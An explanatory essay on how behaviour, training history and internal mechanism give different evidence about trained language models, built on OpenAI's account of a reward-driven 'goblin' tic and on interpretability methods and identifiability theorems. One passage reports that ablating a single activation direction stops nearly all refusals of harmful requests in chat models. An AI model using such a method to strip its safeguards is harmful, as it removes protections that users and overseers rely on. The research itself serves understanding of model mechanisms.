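# Evidence about what a trained AI model does, how training produced it, and what mechanism causes it

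## What are the three kinds of evidence about a trained model?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. A training procedure sets the weights through many small adjustments. Engineers choose the data and the objective, but not the details of the result. People who study a trained network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can therefore ask what it does, how training produced that behaviour, and which internal process causes it. Records of the model's outputs, facts about its training, and measurements of its internal activity are three kinds of evidence, and someone can have plenty of one kind and none of another. Investigators at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had a good deal of the first two in one case.

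### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the company's account of why its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit first became clear in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. After users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

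Mentions of the creatures rose again a few months later with GPT-5.4, and this time staff could see where they occurred. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each set by a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

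All of this is evidence about behaviour. It shows that the models had the habit, that the habit grew, and under which conditions it was strongest. It is also evidence against the habit being a fashion picked up from the internet, which OpenAI reasoned would have spread more evenly. It doesn't otherwise identify the cause. The Nerdy prompt's request for whimsy may explain some of the mentions, but a third of them came from responses without that prompt.

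OpenAI then looked at the model's training, which included reinforcement learning. In this method, the model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. One of the rewards was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. Using Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward favoured the answers containing those words. OpenAI also tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose in nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with the prompt, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to answers given without it.

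Reuse of the model's own answers probably contributed to the tic. Some of these answers went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further searching identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

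This is good but incomplete evidence about training history. It shows that a particular reward pushed the model toward goblins, but not how much of the habit that reward explains. In nearly a quarter of the datasets, the reward did not favor goblins, and OpenAI does not describe repeating a training run with only the reward removed, which would help measure how much the reward contributed.

OpenAI reported no study of the model's internals, so there is no evidence about the mechanism. Its description of the feedback loop ends with the model becoming "even more comfortable producing the tic", which doesn't identify a mechanism. Several mechanisms would fit what OpenAI did report. Training may have strengthened a single internal representation of whimsical tone, which the Nerdy prompt activates fully and an ordinary prompt activates a little. It may instead have raised the probability of certain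 words wherever the model is about to use a metaphor, whatever the tone. There could also be two separate processes, one for the Nerdy prompt and one for ordinary prompts.

OpenAI didn't need to examine the model's internals to respond to the habit. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, filtered creature words out of its training data, and added an instruction to Codex to keep GPT-5.5 from talking about creatures. But the mechanism would matter to someone who wanted to know whether a fix had removed the habit or only hidden it.

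### From training run to output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next; software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes where this ability comes from: a network typically starts with random weights, and training updates them in ways that improve its predictions in the kinds of contexts it has met. At each step the training program measures the error, or loss, on a small batch of text, works out in which direction each weight would have to move to reduce the loss, and moves all the weights a little way in that direction:

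θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the weights after t steps, L for the loss on the current batch, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. Practical training programs use refinements of this rule. Pretraining is the first long run on general text, and fine-tuning is any later training on smaller, chosen data or on rewards. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The random seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

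Let h be the whole training history of a model: its starting weights, the data and their order, the objectives, the rewards and every update. Then

h → θ → f

A training history h produces weights θ, and the weights compute a function f that maps an input x to an output f(x). The three most important terms below refer to different parts of this sequence.

**Behaviour** is f as an outsider sees it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of research on the internals of neural networks, defines the study of behaviour as the study of pairs of inputs and outputs, with the inputs drawn from a finite test set. f covers every prompt that anyone could type, so a test of perhaps a few thousand prompts covers only a small part of it. What a model says about itself is also behavioural evidence, because it is an output. Because a language model computes probabilities,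 a single reply is only a sample from f, and a frequency over many replies, such as OpenAI's 66.7%, is much better evidence than any one mention of a goblin.

**Training history** is denoted h. In *Position*, a paper that calls for a science of training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe finished models as snapshots of the training process. They distinguish why a model gave a certain output on a certain input from why it developed the behaviour at all, and they think AI research has neglected the second question.

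Even a question about training history can be ambiguous. Biderman and colleagues give the example of data attribution, which means estimating which training examples are responsible for a behaviour. Researchers can estimate an example's effect if the data were reshuffled and the model trained again, or its effect on this particular model in the actual run. The answers can differ because data seen late in training have more influence on the model, and Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two. The random seed raises a similar problem. A researcher who averages over many seeds treats the details of any one run as noise, but those details may be part of the explanation for a particular deployed model's behaviour.

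**Mechanism** is the internal process by which a finished model turns x into f(x). Knowing the mechanism requires a description of this computation that a person can follow. The weights alone don't provide one. Anyone can download a model with open weights and have every number its behaviour depends on, yet still have no idea why it brings up goblins.

Such descriptions come at more than one level. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a cash register, using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr. The register performs addition. It follows some procedure, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying, and runs it on a physical device, such as a mechanical one or a silicon chip. The addition is behaviour, while the procedure and the device are both part of the mechanism.

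### Tools for studying mechanisms

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. The activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total that later layers take as input. Attention heads within a layer carry information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons transform the information at each position.

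The simplest tool is the **probe**, a small classifier that researchers train to read information from the activations. Someone investigating the goblins might train a probe to distinguish activations from whimsical answers and activations from sober ones. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about tone, or about something correlated with tone. The model may not use that information, because activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues therefore do not count probing alone as mechanistic evidence. They require a mechanistic study to engage with the model's internals and also intervene on them, so that it can support a causal claim.

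**Ablation** and **activation patching** are interventions of this kind. The experimenter picks a set of components S, overwrites their activations while the model is running, and lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. The effect on an input x is

s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x) with S overwritten)

where M is some number computed from the output, for example the score that the model gives to "goblin" as the next word. In ablation the replacement values are usually zeros or averages. In patching they come from a run on a different input, which might be the same question without the Nerdy prompt. If the goblin score drops sharply, S contributed to it on that input. If the score stays where it was, S may still have been involved, since other components can sometimes do the same job.

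**Steering** adds a chosen vector to a model's existing activations. If adding the vector reliably makes sober answers whimsical, the model's later layers respond to that direction, which is evidence that it can influence tone. Further tests are needed to determine whether tone normally depends on that direction.

These experiments need sensible units to act on, and single neurons have turned out to be poor ones, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have turned instead to **features**. A feature, in the usual working sense, is a direction in the space of activations that they can read as one concept. To find features they often train a **sparse autoencoder**, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock:

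activations ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is the direction for one feature, and its coefficient α measures how strongly that feature is present on a given input. For most inputs, nearly all the coefficients are zero.

A **circuit** is a set of connected components or features that together carry out one computation. In the best-known example, a text contains the tokens A B C and later A B again, so C is a good guess for the next token. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers studying a small two-layer transformer found an attention head that writes information about each token into the position after it. The position of C therefore carries information about the B before it. A second head, called an induction head, works at the later B. It attends to the position that carries this information and raises the probability of C. Ablating induction heads damages the model's ability to use earlier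 text in this way. This is about as complete as mechanistic explanations get, because it covers the parts, what passes between them, and what will fail if someone removes one.

### One measurement, several questions

The kind of evidence often differs from the kind of question it helps answer. OpenAI counted goblin mentions in outputs over the course of training, which is behavioural evidence, and used the counts to support a claim about history. A patching experiment also ends with someone reading an output, but its purpose is to learn about a mechanism. An inquiry into history can also suggest which behaviour to measure. OpenAI's search of the fine-tuning data led to odd creatures whose frequency in the model's answers OpenAI could then check.

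Barez and colleagues include data attribution in their survey but say it is generally not a tool of mechanistic analysis, because it traces a behaviour to the training data without examining the computation in between. They add that researchers increasingly combine data attribution with mechanistic analysis, using a mechanistic study to guess where a behaviour came from and then searching the training data to check the guess.

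How much one kind of evidence helps answer another question varies. Evidence *constrains* the answer if it rules out some of the candidate answers, and *fixes* the answer if it leaves only one. If two or more incompatible candidates are consistent with everything that is known, the evidence *underdetermines* the answer.

In the goblin case, the candidate histories included an internet fashion, the Nerdy reward, and the reuse of the model's own answers as training data. Another candidate was that the Nerdy prompt caused the habit, with little contribution from training. Mentions were concentrated under one personality, which made the internet fashion unlikely. They rose further in GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality, so the prompt could not be the only cause. The reward and the reuse of answers remain, and OpenAI accepts both because they are compatible. The evidence therefore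 fixes whether training on the model's side of the conversation spread the habit, but only constrains how much each source contributed. Whether evidence fixes an answer depends on how finely one divides the candidates. OpenAI's evidence rules out almost none of the candidate mechanisms.

The idea that different inquiries can narrow each other's answers has a history in neuroscience. He et al. describe "mutual constraints" between Marr's levels of analysis: knowing which problem a system solves narrows the search for its algorithm, and knowing what its physical parts can do rules out algorithms that they couldn't run. How far behaviour, training history and mechanism constrain each other in a neural network is an empirical question, and in places a mathematical one.

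### Earlier versions of the distinction

Biologists had to separate these questions long before language models existed. In 1963 the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen listed four questions about animal behaviour: what causes it in the moment, how it develops over the animal's life, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. A blackbird sings because of hormones and circuits in its brain, because it heard other blackbirds when young, because song attracts mates, and because its ancestors sang. All four explanations can be true at once. The four questions may be useful to people who study AI, according to He et al.

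Tinbergen's questions fit trained models fairly well. His first question is about mechanism, and his question about development corresponds to one about training history. Survival value roughly corresponds to the reward a behaviour received or the reduction in loss it produced. Evolution corresponds, more loosely, to what passes from one model to the next, as the goblins seem to have done when old answers became new training data.

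*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sorts explanations along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It applies them to work on in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights, and on grokking, where a network memorises its training examples and, much later, begins to get new ones right. The difference between explaining one run of a finished model and explaining how the model came to be as it is fits most naturally under temporal scope.

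The philosopher Fred Dretske (2004) draws the same distinction in terms of causes in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*. A triggering cause is an event that the effect regularly follows, and a structuring cause is whatever makes the triggering cause produce that effect. For example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. For a language model, the prompt is the triggering cause and training is a structuring cause.

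Lockery and Stich (1989) give a better example in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*. On a warm day, a friend's garage door opens by itself. The heat has bent a metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit that starts the motor. One can trace every step and still wonder why anybody would connect a thermostat to a garage door. The open door might cool the house or let the dog out, or the connection might be a joke, and inspecting the strip and the motor won't show which.

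Their other example, also from Dretske, is close to reinforcement learning. A rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. At first, the internal state that registers the light has no effect on the rat's paws. With training, that state comes to cause the pressing, because the reward depends on the light. In OpenAI's training, the Nerdy prompt corresponds to the light, and using the creature metaphor corresponds to pressing the lever. Someone who knew only the schedule of rewards would have expected goblins under the Nerdy prompt and very few elsewhere. But mentions without the prompt rose almost in step with mentions under it, so training must have tied the goblins, at least in part, to something in the model that is also active in ordinary conversation. No one can identify it from the record of rewards, and OpenAI has not reported looking for it.

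## Can behaviour show which mechanism produces it?

OpenAI's staff could have kept questioning the goblin models indefinitely. Whether enough questions would ever reveal a machine's mechanism is an old problem. Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, treated it precisely in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956).

### Machines that no test can separate

Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. At each step, the experimenter supplies an input, and the machine moves to a state that depends on that input and its present state. Its output depends on its state. The experimenter can choose inputs and watch outputs but can't open the machine.

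Machines with different internal states can respond identically to every sequence of inputs. For example, a lamp that lights on every third press of a button could be controlled by a machine with three states arranged in a circle, or by one with six states in a circle and the lamp on in two of them. No sequence of presses can distinguish the two designs. Moore proved that among machines that can get from any state to any other, there is a smallest one with a given behaviour, and it is unique apart from the names of its states. An experimenter who observes only behaviour can at best learn this smallest machine, and the real device may have more states.

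No experiment can establish from outputs alone how a machine will behave later, because some other machine would have given the same outputs throughout and would differ in a later experiment. For example, a machine that lights a lamp each time a button is pressed might count the presses and stop lighting it after the millionth. An experimenter who knows an upper limit on the machine's number of states can rule out alternatives that need more states, and Moore showed that a finite experiment is then enough to determine later behaviour, though it may be far too long to run. A combination lock that opens after twenty correct digits in a row needs only about twenty states, but someone without the combination may have to try 10²⁰ sequences.

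In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) used a similar idea to argue against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly. He imagined programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite. When an interrogator types a sentence, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine repeats the search with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block argued that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

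A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes the conclusion about intelligence. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, and that its internal processes are irrelevant. Even if the reply is right, an hour of conversation might not reveal whether a system is searching a list or working out its answers.

The obvious objection is that the list would be too large to store. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that behaviourists were making a claim about the concept of intelligence, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. This is a fair answer to a behaviourist, but someone testing an actual chatbot wants to know which mechanism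 that chatbot uses. If no device could hold the list, the chatbot isn't using it. That conclusion relies on a fact about storage as well as on behaviour, and it still leaves other possible mechanisms. Block describes one that needs no list, a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body to work out which keys the person would press.

### Identical outputs from two small networks

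*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks that anyone could build, unlike Block's machine, which is impossible to build. Both consist of noisy units that are either on or off. The recurrent network has four units, and each one reads the other three. A unit should switch on if an odd number of the units it reads are on, and the four units get this right with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The other network is a chain with no feedback. Its first unit is on or off with equal probability, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly with probability 0.697.

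The experimenter sets the first unit, waits for two updates and reads one unit as the output: the first unit of the recurrent network, or the third unit of the chain. To see why the results agree, write S = +1 for a unit that is off and S = −1 for one that is on. Reading whether an odd number of units are on then amounts to multiplying their values. After two updates the first unit of the recurrent network is

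S₁(2) = noise × S₁(0)³ × S₂(0)² × S₃(0)² × S₄(0)² = noise × S₁(0)

because the squares all equal 1. A unit that is right with probability p contributes a noise factor that averages 2p − 1, so the noise as a whole averages 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155. In the chain, two copying steps each contribute a factor of 0.394, and 0.394² ≈ 0.155. In both systems the output therefore matches the input 57.8% of the time, whatever the other units were doing at the start.

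The systems are still very different inside. He, Wu and colleagues compare their integrated information, a measure from one theory of consciousness of how far a system works as a single whole. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits and the chain has zero.

They also work out how much evidence it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. Let D* be the average evidence that one trial provides, under the best choice of trials, against the closest rival mechanism that would make the claim false. If the experimenter accepts a probability α of asserting the claim wrongly, then

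average number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) / D*

D* is zero for trials that set the input and read the output after two updates, so no number of them will show that the network is recurrent. Recording interior units after the first update can distinguish it from the chain, because the recurrent network's second unit then depends on three other units, while the chain's second unit depends only on the first. With a sensor that misreads one trial in ten, recording a single interior unit brings the odds to 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so in about four trials.

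The two systems match when the experimenter reads the output after two updates, but the probability that it is on can differ between them by 0.48 after one update and by 0.07 after three. Observing more behaviour would therefore distinguish this particular pair. But He, Wu and colleagues prove that, for any delay the experimenter picks, every recurrent network of this kind has a feed-forward equivalent. The equivalent has a separate layer of units for each time step, so matching a network of n units at a delay of T steps takes n(T + 1) units, or twelve for four units and two steps. As in Moore's theorem, a test at a new delay can rule out one feed-forward network, but another of a different size matches the recurrent network at that delay.

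### Equal scores in language models

Trained networks show a looser version of this. He, Wu and colleagues studied ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in random seed. One task used sentences that name two people, repeat one name as the giver of something, and stop just before the recipient. The model had to supply the other name, and all ten models were 91 to 99% accurate. The researchers then replaced the outputs of some attention heads with those heads' outputs on a sentence that repeated the other name, and looked for the smallest set of heads that switched the model's answer on more than 90% of prompts. Two models needed one head, four needed two, three needed three, and in the last model the smallest set the search found had five.

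A larger family of models had a similar spread. Three versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The 1.5-billion-weight version needed two attention heads to do this, while the other two versions needed three each.

This is good evidence that a model's score doesn't determine its circuit, but weaker evidence that its full behaviour doesn't. Models with 91% and 99% accuracy must disagree on some prompts, so a closer comparison of their outputs might tell them apart. The number of heads is also a coarse description of a circuit, since three heads in one model may split a procedure that a single head performs in another.

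In the same paper, five chat models refused between 65 and 91% of a set of harmful requests. A refusal rate alone does not show what the refusals depend on inside the model. Using 120 to 200 live trials per model, He, Wu and colleagues showed that removing a single direction from the activations stops refusals on more than 90% of such requests. In their final check on 572 harmful requests, the altered models refused at most 1.4%.

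### When the complete function fixes the weights

Moore, Block and the feed-forward twins all leave the design of the rival open. If the tester knows the design, behaviour can reveal much more. In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann studied networks of the form

f(x) = c + v₁ tanh(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₙ tanh(wₙ·x + bₙ)

which have one hidden layer of n units and a single output. The function tanh is a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1. Two kinds of change to the weights clearly make no difference to f. One can swap two hidden units along with their weights. One can also reverse the sign of everything going into a unit and of the weight coming out of it, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Sussmann proved that these are the only such changes if the network is minimal, meaning that no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via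 Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020), which relies on the theorem, adds the companion result that a network of this kind is minimal exactly when it is irreducible, or free of redundant units. With three hidden units, the complete function leaves 2³ × 3! = 48 possible sets of weights, and all 48 describe the same computation with different labels and signs.

*For neural networks, function determines form* (1993), by Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag, extended the idea to recurrent networks. In 1994, Charles Fefferman studied networks with many layers and gave conditions under which the function determines even the architecture. The feed-forward twins don't contradict these theorems, because the theorems compare networks within a specified class, and a twin uses a different design to imitate the recurrent network at one delay.

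Current networks mostly use other activation functions, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The strongest result for ReLU networks is in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026), which proves that if the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, there is a region of weight space in which the function determines the weights up to harmless changes. These changes are again swaps of units within a layer, and also rescalings, such as doubling everything going into a unit and halving everything coming out of it.

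The proof uses the shape of the function a ReLU network computes, which is a surface made of flat pieces that meet at creases. Each crease lies where some unit's input crosses zero. Creases from the first layer are straight, while a crease from a later layer bends where it crosses an earlier one, so the bends show which units are in earlier layers. The proof then recovers the weights from the creases' positions and sharpness, except that the function doesn't determine each hidden unit's scale. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 weights (including the biases), but its function can vary in only 13 − 3 = 10 independent ways.

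The "most" in the title refers to architectures. Within an architecture, the theorem guarantees that a region of identifiable weights exists, but not that training ends up there. Grillo and Montúfar also construct networks from which no unit can be removed, but whose weights can still change continuously without changing the function. So minimality, which was enough to make Sussmann's networks identifiable, isn't enough for these.

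### Why finite testing falls short

All these theorems assume that the tester has the output for every possible input, and a crease can easily hide between two test inputs. For example, take three points a < b < c with b in the middle, and add three ReLU units to a network with a single input:

g(x) = max(0, x − a) − 2 max(0, x − b) + max(0, x − c)

This function is zero up to a, rises to a peak at b, and is zero again from c onwards. If no test input lies between a and c, the three extra units don't change any test result. A tester who knows exactly how many units the network has can rule out the extra units, just as a limit on the number of states ruled out the machine that stops after a million presses.

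A tester who knows a network's architecture and can choose any numerical input can do better than scatter test points. Grillo and Montúfar build on a method that Rolnick and Kording published in 2020, which reconstructs a ReLU network's weights by finding where the slope of its output changes abruptly. Testers can't do this with chatbots, because the inputs are tokens, so prompts reach only scattered points of the space in which the first layer works, and because transformers contain operations that these theorems don't cover. Mathematicians have only begun to classify which changes to a transformer's weights leave its function unchanged. Knowing all the weights wouldn't settle the mechanism either, because researchers have found competing accounts of the mechanism even in networks they could inspect in full.

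### What a score on addition can rule out

Testers usually want to rule out one particular kind of mechanism, not to know every weight in the model. They can do this from behaviour if they know what that mechanism would get wrong. Block describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. A game against a single opponent would show that he was relying on their skill, because he would have no moves to copy.

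Memorisation is the mechanism that people testing language models most often want to rule out. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner recommend treating it as the null hypothesis, to be rejected before considering a more interesting explanation. For addition, we can work out exactly what rejecting this hypothesis involves.

Suppose that a model adds two whole numbers from 0 to 999. There are a million ordered pairs and 1,999 possible sums, from 0 to 1,998. The model trains on 10,000 pairs chosen at random, or 1% of the total, and then gets 99% of the unseen pairs right. Here is how some candidate mechanisms would do on unseen pairs:

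| Mechanism | Expected score on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| Look up stored pairs, otherwise guess any of the 1,999 sums | 0.05% |
| Look up stored pairs, otherwise answer 999, the most common sum | 0.1% |
| Look up the pair in either order, otherwise guess | about 1% |
| Give the sum of the nearest stored pair | about 6% |
| Draw a flat surface through three stored pairs and read off the answer | 100% |
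| Add digits from the right and carry | 100% |
| Start at one number and count up by the other | 100% |

The score is overwhelming evidence against the mechanisms in the top four rows, but is consistent with the last three. On a test of 1,000 unseen pairs, the guessing table would average about 0.5 correct answers, and its chance of getting 990 right is less than one in 10³⁰⁰⁰. The flat surface makes no mistakes even though it works from stored examples, because a + b is a linear function, so the sums for any three stored pairs that don't lie on a line determine all the other sums.

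The model's errors may help rule out more mechanisms. Answers that are too low by exactly 10 or 100 would suggest digit-by-digit addition with lost carries, and errors that become more common as the second number grows would suggest counting. If the model answered all million pairs correctly, there would be no errors to examine, and the tester could distinguish carrying from counting only by trying inputs outside the range, where models that agree on the test may give different answers.

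### The need to know what the model has seen

The argument against the lookup table used a fact that appears nowhere in the model's answers, namely that the test pairs were absent from its training data. Let s be the share of test pairs that the model saw in training. A table that guesses when it has no entry will score on average

s + (1 − s)/1999

This is 0.05% if s = 0, about 50% if s = 0.5, and 99% if s = 0.99. If another laboratory trains the same network on 990,000 of the million pairs, and a tester draws questions at random from the full million, the model could again get 99% right. The two testers could even have the same questions and answers in their transcripts. But only the first tester could reject the lookup table, because a table would have done just as well as the model in the second test.

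The second tester can't use the network's size to rule out a lookup table. A complete table of sums takes up about 11 million bits, and even Pythia-160m has 162 million weights.

The tester needs only a good upper limit on s, not a list of the training pairs, and can sometimes calculate that limit from the number of possible inputs and the size of the training set. There are 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, and a training set of a few trillion tokens can include only a negligible fraction of them, so a random pair is almost certainly new. The combinatorial explosion in Block's example is therefore useful in practice, because the more possible inputs there are, the less a tester has to know about the training data.

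That only works if the questions are random. Exam questions and public benchmarks are on the internet, often with their answers, and much of the training data comes from there too. Millière and Buckner compare a model that has met its test questions in training to a student who found the answer key online. Networks can memorise huge numbers of answers, since experimenters have trained them to reproduce randomly assigned labels, where there was no rule to learn. The companies behind the best-known models don't publish their training data, so an outsider who sees a high score on a public exam often can't put a useful limit on s. Millière and Buckner think memorisation doesn't explain everything large language models can do, but they note that their argument for this didn't identify the mechanisms that explain the rest.

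## Does looking inside a model settle what its mechanism is?

Researchers who have a model's weights can record every activation and rerun the model with any part of it changed, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. These methods rule out many mechanisms that would fit the model's behaviour, but they often leave several possible. Researchers who analysed nearly identical networks have published conflicting accounts of how those networks work.

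### From an observation to a mechanism

If OpenAI had looked inside its goblin models and found a direction in the activations that was strong whenever the tone was whimsical, it would still have been several steps away from identifying a mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps, drawing on neuroscience, where researchers have been making the same mistakes for longer.

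An investigator has to decide what kind of part to look for, such as a neuron, an attention head or a pattern across a whole layer. The mechanism may not be organised in the units that the investigator's tool picks out. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read information about an animal's task from the population after excluding the neurons that individually responded to it. Someone who studied only those selective neurons would have missed the information in the rest of the population.

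Even if a probe for tone succeeded, it would take an intervention to show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Hu and colleagues cite work by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that models encoded linguistic properties even when their training task didn't require them.

If an intervention does change the output, the part is causally relevant, but its role may still be unclear. Suppose an attention head adds 3 points to the score for "goblin", and a later head adds 1. When an experimenter ablates the first head, the later head adds 3 instead. The score drops from 4 to 3, so the first head seems to contribute 1 point, although it was adding 3. Rushing and Nanda found this kind of self-repair in language models in 2024. Later components partly made up for ablated heads, by an amount that varied from input to input, so a small effect doesn't show that a part was contributing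 little.

A large effect can also mislead researchers about what a part does. Silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately stops the bird from singing, but the bird recovers its song after permanent damage to the same region. Silencing the region suddenly had disrupted downstream circuits. To identify a part's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation it supposedly performs, then predicting which later quantities should change and which should not.

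Knowing what each part does doesn't tell us how the parts depend on one another. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has planned, neurons in both halves of its brain stay active. Each half might keep this activity going alone, or the two might depend on each other. In 2016 Li and colleagues briefly silenced one half, and its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the end of the waiting period. So either half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which experiments on one half alone could not have shown.

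Finally, an investigator can vary the conditions and see which parts of the explanation still hold. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders several times and found that individual features could change between runs, while the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. An explanation based on individual features may therefore depend partly on the random seed used to train the autoencoder.

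### Swapping values between inputs

The interchange intervention is a stricter test than ablation, because it checks what a part represents as well as whether it matters. A very small network is enough to show how it works. The task is XOR, which means answering 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and the network has two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

It answers 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ is greater than one half.

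| Inputs a, b | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Alice proposes that h₁ records whether at least one input is 1 (OR), that h₂ records whether both are (AND), and that the network outputs 1 when OR is true and AND is false. Bob agrees about the two units but thinks the network outputs 1 when OR and AND differ. No ordinary input can settle this, because they disagree only about what happens when OR is false and AND is true, which is impossible for any pair of inputs.

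An experimenter can create the missing case. She runs the network on a source input of 1, 1 and records that h₂ = 1. Then she runs it on a base input of 0, 0, overwrites h₂ with the recorded value, and lets the network finish. It computes 0 − 2 × 1 = −2 and outputs 0. Alice's algorithm, with OR taken from the base and AND from the source, also gives 0. Bob's gives 1, so Bob is wrong.

A proposal's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which the altered network and the altered algorithm agree. Each unit has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. Alice's proposal scores 1 because the two agree on all 16 pairs for both units, and Bob's scores 0.94 because they agree on 15.

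Carol now suggests that the network counts the ones and answers 1 if the count is one, with h₁ and h₂ together storing the count. To test this, the experimenter has to overwrite both units at once. Doing so has the same effect as feeding in the source input, so Carol's proposal also scores 1. Her proposal could be a rival to Alice's or a coarser description of the same computation, and we can't tell which from the score.

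### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined how many explanations would pass the field's own tests. They trained networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their main example, which has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, computes XOR perfectly.

They searched in two directions, which roughly match the two approaches that Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe in their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A researcher can find the important parts of a network and then work out what they do, or start with a hypothesis about what the network does and look for parts that do it.

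Starting with the parts, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network as if it were a complete network. They kept those with a circuit error of zero, where

circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network agree)

They found 85 such circuits in a network with only six hidden units. For each circuit, they looked for consistent ways to read the units as logic gates. A reading was consistent if applying each unit's gate to the values assigned to earlier units always gave the value assigned to that unit. The average circuit had 535.8 consistent readings, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

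When the researchers started with the algorithm, they tried only two candidates. They found a total of 159 ways to map the two onto the network, with both reaching an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.

A second network of the same size shows where some of these numbers come from. One of its circuits had 24 consistent readings, two of which assign the same gates to all four hidden units in the circuit. In one, the output unit negates a unit in the second hidden layer. In the other, it switches on if that unit is off and its neighbour is on. The readings disagree only when both units are off, which doesn't happen on any of the four inputs. As with Alice and Bob, an interchange intervention could distinguish them, but the consistency check doesn't include one.

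Interchange interventions do better in the same network. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 logical formulas for XOR, and four had valid placements. The test therefore constrained the algorithm a good deal but didn't fix it.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. Among networks for which the search found at least one explanation, as the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A much larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

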